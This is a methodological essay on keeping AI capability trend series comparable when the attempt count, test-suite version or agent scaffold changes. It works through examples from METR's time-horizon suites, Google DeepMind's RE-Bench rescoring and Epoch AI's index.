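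Switching from pass@10 to pass@1 can understate progress but not overstate it. If the old model has a pass@10 of 0.60 and the new one has a pass@1 of 0.75, pass@1 rose by at least 15 points. A switch in the opposite direction is harder to interpret. If the old model has a pass@1 of 0.30 and the new one has a pass@10 of 0.60, the new model's pass@1 may be twice as high or much lower. Its pass@10 would have to exceed 0.97 to prove any gain in pass@1.

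Google DeepMind varied the number of attempts within a single comparison of cyber results. It counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. On its "key skills" set of 48 challenges, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and earlier Gemini models 10 to 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. If it had 50 attempts at each of these, the bounds imply that with 10 attempts it would have solved between about 1.6 and 6 on average. Google DeepMind reports a significant increase over Gemini 2.0 at every difficulty level, but some of that increase may come from the extra attempts.

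### What an assumed spread of difficulty adds

The bounds are wide because they allow any spread of difficulty. Researchers who study repeated sampling usually assume that the chances of success on different tasks follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If both parameters are small, most tasks are nearly always or nearly never solved, and if both are large, most tasks are about equally hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives pass@k under this assumption, which for whole numbers of attempts can be written

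$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Assuming that per-task success rates follow a Beta distribution isn't enough to convert mean pass@1 to pass@10. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.7$, mean pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@10 is 0.62. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 7$, mean pass@1 is also 0.30, but pass@10 is 0.91. Choosing between these distributions requires the number of successful attempts on each task, not just a list of the tasks solved at least once, because such a list doesn't distinguish a task solved once in ten attempts from one solved every time.

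Assuming a Beta distribution works fairly well when the numbers of successes and attempts on each problem are available. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted the distribution to these counts and checked its predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem. Their data included AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to test a model's safeguards. The predictions were at least as accurate as those from earlier methods for every model, number of attempts and sampling budget they tried.

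In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions and tested them on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded trials per task. Using 10 of those trials per task, they estimated the probability that all of 60 attempts would succeed. Their average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for plugging in observed success rates. They recommend the direct estimator when there are at least k trials, because it was then more accurate than the fitted curve in every comparison they made.

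Neither study justifies guessing a Beta distribution from a suite average. They also give limited support for converting scores from tests of agents. Tironi and colleagues took their task data only from reasoning benchmarks, and Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. A scaffold that passes notes from a failed attempt to the next one breaks that assumption, and its score could exceed the upper bound above.

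Conversion is least reliable for the hardest tasks. Kazdan and colleagues point out that pass@k at high k depends almost entirely on tasks with a success rate close to zero, and tests with few attempts reveal little about those. GPT-5 always failed some tasks in METR's tests. If "always" means six failures out of six, a true success rate of 0.1 would produce that result more than half the time, and at least one of ten attempts would then succeed 65% of the time. If the true rate is zero, pass@k is zero for every k.

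If a source reports counts for each task but fewer than k attempts, fitting a Beta distribution is reasonable, provided the author labels the result as an extrapolation. If it reports only a suite average, the series should show the whole interval of possible values. One could also draw a plausible curve within that interval, but any conclusion that depends on the curve would be based on a guess.

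### Google DeepMind's recalculated research score

One of the largest published effects of a change in convention comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. Google tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 on five of them. Each solution is scored on a scale where a poor starting solution gets 0 and a good solution written by a human expert gets 1.

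*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of several developers' reports, says that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 and later recalculated it to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. In the card of 9 May 2025, Google gives 0.73 and explains that it corrected the result by recalculating it "using METR's methodology". The model was the same, so in the first section's equation the whole increase of nearly 0.6 comes from the protocol. The number of attempts may not account for all of it, because Google may also have fixed something else when it "corrected" the result.

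Google's later tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro show what such a method involves. The agent had a total of 32 hours per task, which Google divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours. Google made more runs than it needed, repeatedly drew a sample of them, and took the best score in each sample. On one task the agent couldn't see its own score and so couldn't have picked its best run, and there Google used the average. (Whether one 32-hour run would beat 16 short ones is a question about budgets.)

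When a report gives the best score from k runs (best-of-k by score), the bounds for pass@k don't apply, because a solution can score above 1. If no run scores below 0, the expected best score lies between the average score and k times the average. For an average of 0.15 and 16 runs, the range is 0.15 to 2.4. A useful conversion requires the scores of the individual runs.

The May card also uses both conventions. Google reported the new 0.73 but still wrote that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and cited the model's poor median performance as evidence that it probably couldn't speed up AI research much. Someone who copied the 0.73 into a series of single-attempt scores would record an almost fivefold jump for an unchanged model.

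### Any success in ten, or the average attempt?

Anthropic once explained that it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 10 tries because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to succeed much more often. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that users can often make many attempts or choose the best of several outputs, so a single-attempt score understates how useful the model is to them.

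Both arguments are good for a safety decision about a particular model, where missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm, but they are weaker for a trend. How easily a developer can turn 10% into 90% has to be measured and may differ between models. Extra attempts also help only users who can recognise a success and tolerate failures.

Pass@1 also still distinguishes between strong models after pass@10 has approached its maximum. The choice of metric can determine whether progress seems to speed up or slow down, as in this invented series of four models on a suite of equally hard tasks.

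| Model | pass@1 | Gain | pass@10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | | 10% | |
| Second | 3% | +2 | 26% | +17 |
| Third | 10% | +7 | 65% | +39 |
| Fourth | 30% | +20 | 97% | +32 |

Each gain is larger than the one before when measured by pass@1, but progress slows at the last step when measured by pass@10, even though neither column contains an error or a change of protocol. Pass@10 is better for early warning while scores are low, and pass@1 is better for comparing rates of improvement across a wide range of ability. The most useful thing a tester can publish is the number of attempts and successes on each task, because both metrics can be calculated from those counts.

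### Trials, tasks and error bars

The number of trials, n, determines how precise a score is, while k determines what it measures. *PythonSaga (2024)* describes a case where n and k are easy to confuse. The developers of StarCoder, a programming model, ran 200 trials per problem on open models and 20 on models available only through an API. Most such models are compared at k = 1, where both sets of scores measure the same thing, but the scores from 20 trials are noisier.

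Repeated trials reduce only one source of error. If the tasks are a random sample from some larger population of tasks, the standard error of mean pass@1 is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V + \frac{W}{n}\right)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the success rates between tasks and $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single trial on a given task. More trials shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.7$ has $V = W = 0.105$, which gives the following errors.

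| Tasks | Trials per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 5.4 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.1 points |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 3.6 points |

Running 160 tasks once gives a more precise estimate than running 40 tasks ten times, with less than half as many runs. Even unlimited trials on 40 tasks leave a 95% interval of about 10 points (two standard errors) on either side. The uncertainty is larger for Google DeepMind's 12 hard cyber challenges, where a score of 6 out of 12 has a standard error of about 14 points from the choice of challenges and random variation between runs combined.

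Error bars should include the error from sampling tasks only if the score is meant to generalize beyond those tasks. For mean pass@1 on all 40 tasks of version 1.2, the tasks are fixed, so the standard error with 10 trials per task is only 1.6 points. For a claim about hacking ability in general, the standard error is the full 5.4 points, assuming the 40 tasks are representative. Published intervals may include error from trials, tasks, or both, so the recording sheet should note which.

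Comparisons between models are more precise if both models attempt the same tasks, because a suite that happens to be easy raises both scores. If each model attempts a separate random sample of 40 tasks, with 10 trials per task, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7.6 points. With a shared set of tasks, the standard error falls to about 4 points if the gap between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points.

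Pass@k takes more data to estimate than pass@1. For a task with a success rate of 0.1, the true pass@10 is 0.65, but one batch of 10 attempts gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, with a standard error of 48 points. With 100 attempts and Chen and colleagues' formula, the standard error falls to 12 points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact variance for independent attempts. Extrapolating to a k beyond the number of trials also reduces precision. In Tironi and colleagues' experiment with 30 mathematics problems and 5 trials each, the 95% intervals for performance over 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide.

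## Joining scores from different versions of a test suite

Converting attempt counts helps only if both models faced the same tasks. Models tested a few years apart rarely have, because testers revise their suites. Testers add harder tasks once the best models solve nearly everything, remove or repair tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and correct their estimates of how long a task takes a person. Sometimes they run only part of a suite to save time, as with the subsets of SWE-bench Verified.

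A revision rarely changes all models' scores by the same amount. Suppose that 4 tasks in a suite of 40 are broken and no model can pass them. A model that solves 18 tasks scores 45%, and one that solves 36 scores 90%. After the tester removes the broken tasks, the scores rise to 50% and 100%. The gap between the models has grown from 45 percentage points to 50, although neither model has changed.

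Correcting human times affects only time horizons. Doubling the human time for every task leaves the horizon's doubling time unchanged, but doubling it only for long tasks raises the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones, which makes progress seem faster.

### Four remedies

The best remedy is to run every model on the new version, so that no scores need adjusting. This also takes the most work. METR estimates that evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of calendar time. A tester preparing a new version should run it on old models before developers withdraw them, as METR did with o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4.

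A tester who kept the results for each task can instead recompute old and new scores on the tasks that both versions share. AISI did something similar with the 70-task subset of its cyber suite. A task counts as shared only if its instructions, environment and scoring are unchanged. If only the human completion time changed, the old runs are still valid, and the tester can apply the same time to old and new runs. However, the shared tasks are fewer and usually easier, so the strongest models may solve almost all of them, which would make progress seem to slow down.

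Many testers publish only a total score for each model. If some models have totals on both versions, an analyst can use these overlap models to measure how the versions differ and convert the remaining scores. This method, called linking, depends on assumptions that rescoring avoids.

If two versions share no tasks and no model has been scored on both, the only honest choice is to break the series and draw two lines. Readers can still compare growth rates before and after the break if both versions measure the same kind of ability, but they can't tell how much better the first model after the break is than the last one before it.

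### Linking step by step

Linking starts by putting scores on a scale where a change of version might plausibly shift every model's score by the same amount. This is a logarithmic scale for time horizons and usually the logit, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, for success rates, where $s$ is the share of tasks solved. Success rates need converting because adding 10 percentage points to every score would turn 95% into an impossible 105%. On the logit scale, a shift that raises 20% to 30% also raises 80% to 87% and 95% to 97%.

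Write $y(m,v)$ for the converted score of model $m$ on version $v$. The additive model is

$$y(m,v) = a_m + g_v + e_{m,v}$$

where $a_m$ is the effect of the model, $g_v$ is the effect of the version (or of any other part of the protocol) and $e_{m,v}$ is chance. For an overlap model, subtracting the old score from the new one cancels $a_m$ and leaves $g_{new} - g_{old}$ plus noise. The link is the average of these differences over all $k$ overlap models:

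$$L = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m}\left[y(m,\text{new}) - y(m,\text{old})\right]$$

Adding $L$ to each remaining old score puts it on the new scale. For example, suppose three overlap models have horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes on the old version and 14, 25 and 60 minutes on the new one. The differences are 0.49, 0.32 and 0.58 doublings, which average 0.46, so the link multiplies old horizons by about 1.38. A model with a 15-minute horizon on the old version gets a horizon of about 21 minutes on the new scale.

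If no model was tested on both versions, the data can't determine the link between them. Adding a constant to $a_m$ for every model tested on the new version and subtracting it from $g_{new}$ leaves every predicted score unchanged. Extending the old trend line to the date of the first new model and treating any gap as the effect of the suite assumes that the trend continued unchanged, so this method can't be used to test whether the trend changed.

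The link also has its own error. If the differences between versions vary from model to model with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the link is about $s/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of models tested on both versions. All the converted scores use the same link, so an error in it shifts them all by the same amount. The error bars on individual models don't show this shared error, and adding more models tested on only one version doesn't reduce it.

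Suppose that developers release models at an even pace over two years, the suite changes halfway through, and horizons truly double every six months. If the link places the later models half a doubling too high relative to the earlier ones, a straight line fitted through all the points gives a doubling time of about 5 months. If it places them half a doubling too low, the fitted doubling time is 7.4 months. In general, a link error of $\delta$ doublings over a period $T$ changes the fitted slope by $1.5\,\delta/T$. On a chart, an upward error would appear as a jump at the join, which is easy to mistake for a burst of progress.

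### Price indices and exam papers

Statistical offices face the same difficulty when they change the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. They solve it by chain-linking, which means pricing both baskets in one overlap period, then multiplying the old basket's price change up to that period by the new basket's change after it. If the old basket becomes 10% more expensive before the link and the new one 5% more expensive after it, the index goes from 100 to 110 to 115.5. Even if the new basket costs far more than the old one, the difference doesn't affect the index, because only changes within each basket count.

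An evaluator can do the same with AI tests by measuring the growth from model A to model B on the old suite and from B to C on the new one, then adding the two in doublings. Model B, which is tested on both suites, serves as the overlap period. Statisticians can price thousands of goods in the overlap period, but an evaluator may have only a handful of models, each with a noisy score. Errors also build up along the chain. A series that passes through four suite versions has three links, and if each has an independent error of 0.2 doublings, the last scores are uncertain by about 0.35 doublings relative to the first.

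Exam boards use a similar method, called equating, to allow for a new paper being harder or easier than the last one. They can have one group of candidates sit both papers, which corresponds to linking through overlap models, or include some of the same questions in both, which corresponds to using shared tasks. The shared questions should resemble the full paper in content and difficulty.

Equating has stricter conditions than chain-linking. Both exam papers must measure the same ability, and the conversion should be the same whichever group of candidates the exam board uses to calculate it. An evaluator can check the second condition by calculating the link separately from weak and strong overlap models. If the two links differ, the additive model is wrong.

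A common response is linear equating, which lets the new version stretch the scale as well as shift it:

$$y^{*} = \mu_{new} + \frac{\sigma_{new}}{\sigma_{old}}\,(y - \mu_{old})$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the overlap models' scores on each version. The distinction matters a great deal for trends. A pure shift leaves the growth rate within each version alone, but a stretch of 1.25 makes every growth rate 25% higher on the new version. Estimating a stretch requires overlap models that are spread widely in ability.

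### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to many different tests at once. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, working out their relative difficulty wherever the same models took several of them. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a set of methods developed for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

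where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Taking the logit of both sides gives $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, which is the additive model with a separate stretch for each benchmark. The stretch is necessary because benchmarks differ so much. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on the index for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

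Only differences on the scale are meaningful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out that adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or rescaling everything, fits the data equally well. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

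For their paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models scored on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to link the benchmarks. The current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near 0 or 100% is weak evidence of how capable a model is. New benchmarks pose the same problem because few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

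The index also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If Claude models were the only link between those two benchmarks, the index's estimate of their relative difficulty would be wrong. Using many overlap models from different developers makes this error less likely.

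Two versions of the same index can be incomparable if there are too few links between their data. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial online summary of the organisation's work, Anthropic adapted the method for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its private data has so few connections to the public data that its scores can't be compared directly with those Epoch AI publishes.

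### METR's change of suite

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), which combined two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks. In January 2026, version 1.1 (TH1.1) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 from HCAST and removing 15. METR also changed 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31.

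The two versions share 155 tasks, of which 102 are unchanged. METR changed only the human time for another 13, so old runs on those are still usable. METR has published data for both versions, so outsiders could try comparing scores on these 115 tasks. At most 14 of them are long, though, which is too few to learn much about the strongest models.

METR instead reran 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. Apart from those that were no longer available, it left out some that were too far behind the best models to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. METR's table of changes gives both horizons for seven models. (These are the January 2026 figures, from before METR corrected its curve fitting in March.)

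| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

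METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random noise, and a small share to the new software for running the tests.

A constant link doesn't fit these numbers. The average shift is +0.30 doublings for the five recent models, which lengthens their horizons by 23%, and −0.93 for the two versions of GPT-4, which nearly halves theirs. The data therefore fail the exam boards' condition that every group should give the same conversion. The average over all seven models is −0.06 doublings, which makes the two suites look practically interchangeable only because the two groups' shifts nearly cancel. Linear equating gives a stretch of about 1.27 on all seven models but only 1.06 on the five recent ones, so most of the stretch comes from the two versions of GPT-4.

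One possible reason for the large drops is that task length in minutes is an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. In that range, which includes the horizons of both versions of GPT-4, a small change in a model's measured ability produces a large change in minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours also takes a much larger gain in ability than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

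METR's estimates of the doubling time changed as follows.

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with TH1 values for the three oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the period since 2023, estimated growth rose from 4.6-fold a year under TH1 to 6.9-fold under TH1.1. The slight difference between the two sets of models probably doesn't explain the change. A straight line fitted to the seven models in the table above, which are the same under both versions, gives a doubling time of about 174 days under TH1 and 138 under TH1.1, almost the same proportional drop as with the full sets.

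The new estimate of 131 days is inside TH1's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR explains that this is too lenient a test of whether the estimate has changed. The interval shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones. Two suites that share most of their tasks should produce closer estimates than two unrelated suites.

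The full series since 2019 is a naive splice: METR joined TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to TH1.1 values for later models without adjustment. The splice barely affected the overall slope, because the series covers more than 12 doublings, at one every 196 days, and an error of half a doubling makes little difference over that range. METR notes that the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

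Although the total is unchanged, the shape of the curve is different. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as growth over the whole period under TH1, and 2.2 times as fast in the spliced series. Some of the apparent acceleration in METR's chart therefore appeared when METR changed its tasks. It may still be real, since METR considers the new suite better and TH1 may have understated the acceleration. But *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats faster estimated progress as the most relevant news from the update. Readers could easily take this to mean that models had begun to improve faster, when METR had mostly measured the same models again and got a different slope.

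The human times for long tasks are another reason for caution, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In its post on the limitations of time horizons, METR acknowledges that a systematic error in these times could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

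### From o3 to GPT-5, four ways

OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3. METR scored both models on both versions of the test suite, so there are four ways to pair an o3 score with a GPT-5 score.

| Score for o3 | Score for GPT-5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, 94 minutes | TH1, 138 minutes | 0.55 | 204 days |
| TH1.1, 121 minutes | TH1.1, 214 minutes | 0.82 | 137 days |
| TH1, 94 minutes | TH1.1, 214 minutes | 1.19 | 95 days |
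| TH1.1, 121 minutes | TH1, 138 minutes | 0.19 | 596 days |

Someone who copied each model's score from METR's publications at the time, and missed the change of suite, could easily end up comparing scores from different suites. Taking the old score for o3 and the new one for GPT-5 adds the 0.63 doublings that GPT-5 gained from the new suite to the 0.55 that separate the models under TH1, so more than half of the apparent progress comes from the change of tasks. Taking the new score for o3 and the old one for GPT-5 removes most of the progress.

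Two points can't establish a trend, and these two are very uncertain. The 95% interval for o3 under TH1, for example, is 48 to 165 minutes. The four doubling times illustrate how large a splicing error can be, but they are not estimates of how fast AI is improving.

The same numbers can be used to test how well linking works. If METR had scored o3 only on TH1 and GPT-5 only on TH1.1, linking through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would give an average shift of 0.16 doublings. This would raise o3 from 94 minutes to 105 and give a doubling time of 110 days, which is better than the naive splice's 95 days but still well short of the 137 days from METR's own rescoring. The shifts for the three Claude models are so similar that the link's standard error is only 0.04 doublings, but the link underestimates o3's shift by 0.20 doublings. All three models come from one developer,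 which may be why their shifts are closer to each other than to o3's.

Adding the two versions of GPT-4 as overlap models makes the result worse. The average shift becomes −0.28 doublings, o3's score falls to 78 minutes, and the doubling time is 77 days, which is further from 137 than with no adjustment. Overlap models should be close in ability to the models whose scores need converting, and a few such models are more useful than a larger number spread across the whole series.

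METR will need more such links. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. In November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One open-ended task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer programming tasks could extend the existing series if enough models have scores on both suites. Tasks that depend on judgement may measure a different ability, and if so they need their own series, however many models have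 scores on both suites.

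## Differences in scaffold, tools and elicitation effort

Linking can correct for a new suite version, but usually not for a new scaffold, because a new scaffold usually changes some models' scores noticeably more than others.

A scaffold determines how a model must write its commands, how much output it sees after each step, which earlier material is cut from a long record, and when the attempt ends. Models differ in how well they handle each of these. *Cybench* (2024), the paper that introduced the hacking exercises, describes a version of its scaffold with a live terminal, where a command runs only if the model ends it with a newline character. In one attempt, GPT-4o omitted the newline and took eight more rounds to add it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included it every time and used the terminal to control several processes.

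In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) collected scores for three models under different scaffolds. The last column gives the change on the logit scale, where a constant correction would be most likely to work.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Change in points | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% | 7.9 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% | 10.2 | 0.51 |
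| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% | 24.6 | 1.01 |

The GPT-4o and DeepSeek rows compare nearly the same two scaffolds, one with SWE-agent's tools and one called Agentless, yet DeepSeek's model gained twice as much. Part of the difference may come from who ran the tests, because DeepSeek reported the higher score itself and Epoch AI measured the lower one. Brand and Denain also found that some models often failed to call the tools, which ended the attempt, and that developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than others. For more recent models, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on the same test changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

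*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner experiment. It ran ten models under seven scaffolds (also called harnesses) on the same 274 office and programming tasks, once per combination. Results for five of the models show the effect of switching from Claude Code to Goose, an open-source scaffold.

| Model | Score with Claude Code | Score with Goose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
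| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.5 | −0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 69.9 | +3.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 67.0 | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0 | 52.7 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 25.9 | −35.8 |

A link calculated from Kimi-K3 would raise scores by 7 points, and one calculated from Gemma would lower them by 6. No scaffold was best for all ten models. Nine models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher with their best scaffold than with their worst, and Qwen scored 39.2 points higher.

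Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). If newer models likewise vary less than older ones, a scaffold that is hard to use will lower the older models' scores most and make progress look faster than it was.

Some studies find that the choice of scaffold affects results much less than the choice of AI model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted an additive model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst AI model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of AI model explains 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds, and the choice of scaffold explains 0.3%.

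Scaffold differences can distort a trend line more than those figures suggest. An additive model averages each scaffold's effect over all the AI models, so gains for some cancel losses for others. A ninefold difference in variance is only a threefold difference in standard deviation, which is measured in points. A trend also depends on the gaps between successive leading models, which are much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models in a study.

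The effect also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although both estimates are rough.

Scaffolds can change token use much more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models under three scaffolds and found that pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A change of scaffold could therefore have little effect on a fixed-protocol series but a large effect on an actor-budget series.

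### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

When METR updated its task suite to TH1.1, it also switched from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source package from AISI. The switch changed the scaffold and prompts too. To separate the effects of the switch from those of changing the tasks, METR compared five models' results under both packages on the old TH1 tasks.

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change in doublings |
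|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −0.10 |

The confidence intervals for these horizons are so wide that every pair overlaps, but most of that width comes from the choice of tasks. Both runs used the same tasks, so METR compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer under Inspect, but that may be chance. METR considers the task-by-task results reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but doesn't know why they did better under Vivaria.

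The average change of −0.10 doublings (standard error 0.17) does not justify a constant correction, but the slope still changes. A line fitted to these five models by release date gives a doubling time of 122 days under Vivaria and 105 under Inspect, on the same tasks. GPT-4o's drop accounts for much of the difference, because GPT-4o is the oldest of the five by nine months and so has the most influence on the line.

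This doesn't show that Inspect generally produces faster trends. METR also compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 under both packages on the new suite. The horizons were 6, 56 and 116 minutes under Vivaria and 5, 57 and 119 minutes under Inspect, so the gap for o3 had disappeared. METR reasonably concludes that the software accounts for only a small share of the changes in TH1.1, but software that explains little of a change in level can still explain a noticeable share of a change in slope.

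In the TH1.1 series, METR still used the old software, Vivaria, to run o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, because OpenAI was about to withdraw both models. If Vivaria helped that version of GPT-4 as it seems to have helped GPT-4o on the old tasks, GPT-4's horizon under Inspect would be shorter than the published 3.5 minutes, and the trend would be slightly steeper.

### Do developers' own tools do better?

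Anthropic and OpenAI sell programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, that they optimise for their own models. A LessWrong post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that these products account for much of the recent improvement in what AI can do in practice, and that METR's series doesn't capture this improvement because METR uses its own scaffold for every model. A commenter points out that METR has tested both products.

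METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports the most recent of these tests. METR had already measured a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It had also measured GPT-5's horizon with Triframe, in which one copy of the model advises before each step, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex on the new suite.

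METR compared the horizons by randomly resampling its results many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it probably did worse, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR looked for technical faults that could have put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage. It inspected tasks where they did much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored some correct answers that the grading code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It was also concerned that Claude Code might need more tokens, but raising the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. Some of the remaining failures relate to the products' usual interactive use. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to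 reply.

The test can't rule out a moderate advantage. METR used the general version of GPT-5, not the one OpenAI trained for Codex, and says only that it doubts the Codex version would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would be large, equal to 131 days of progress on METR's trend since 2023.

Other tests have found larger benefits. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports notable gains when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models used their developers' scaffolds instead of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. The models also made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls with their developers' scaffolds. As mentioned earlier, Opus 4.5 also gained almost ten points on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Code. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models, including GPT-5.6, under Codex and two other scaffolds, and none of the models did better than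 with mini-SWE-agent. Their scores were 0 to 29 points lower. In Yao and colleagues' data, Codex was not the best scaffold for any of the three GPT-5.6 models on the general tasks, but it was the best for two of them on 26 tasks with images, audio or other non-text material.

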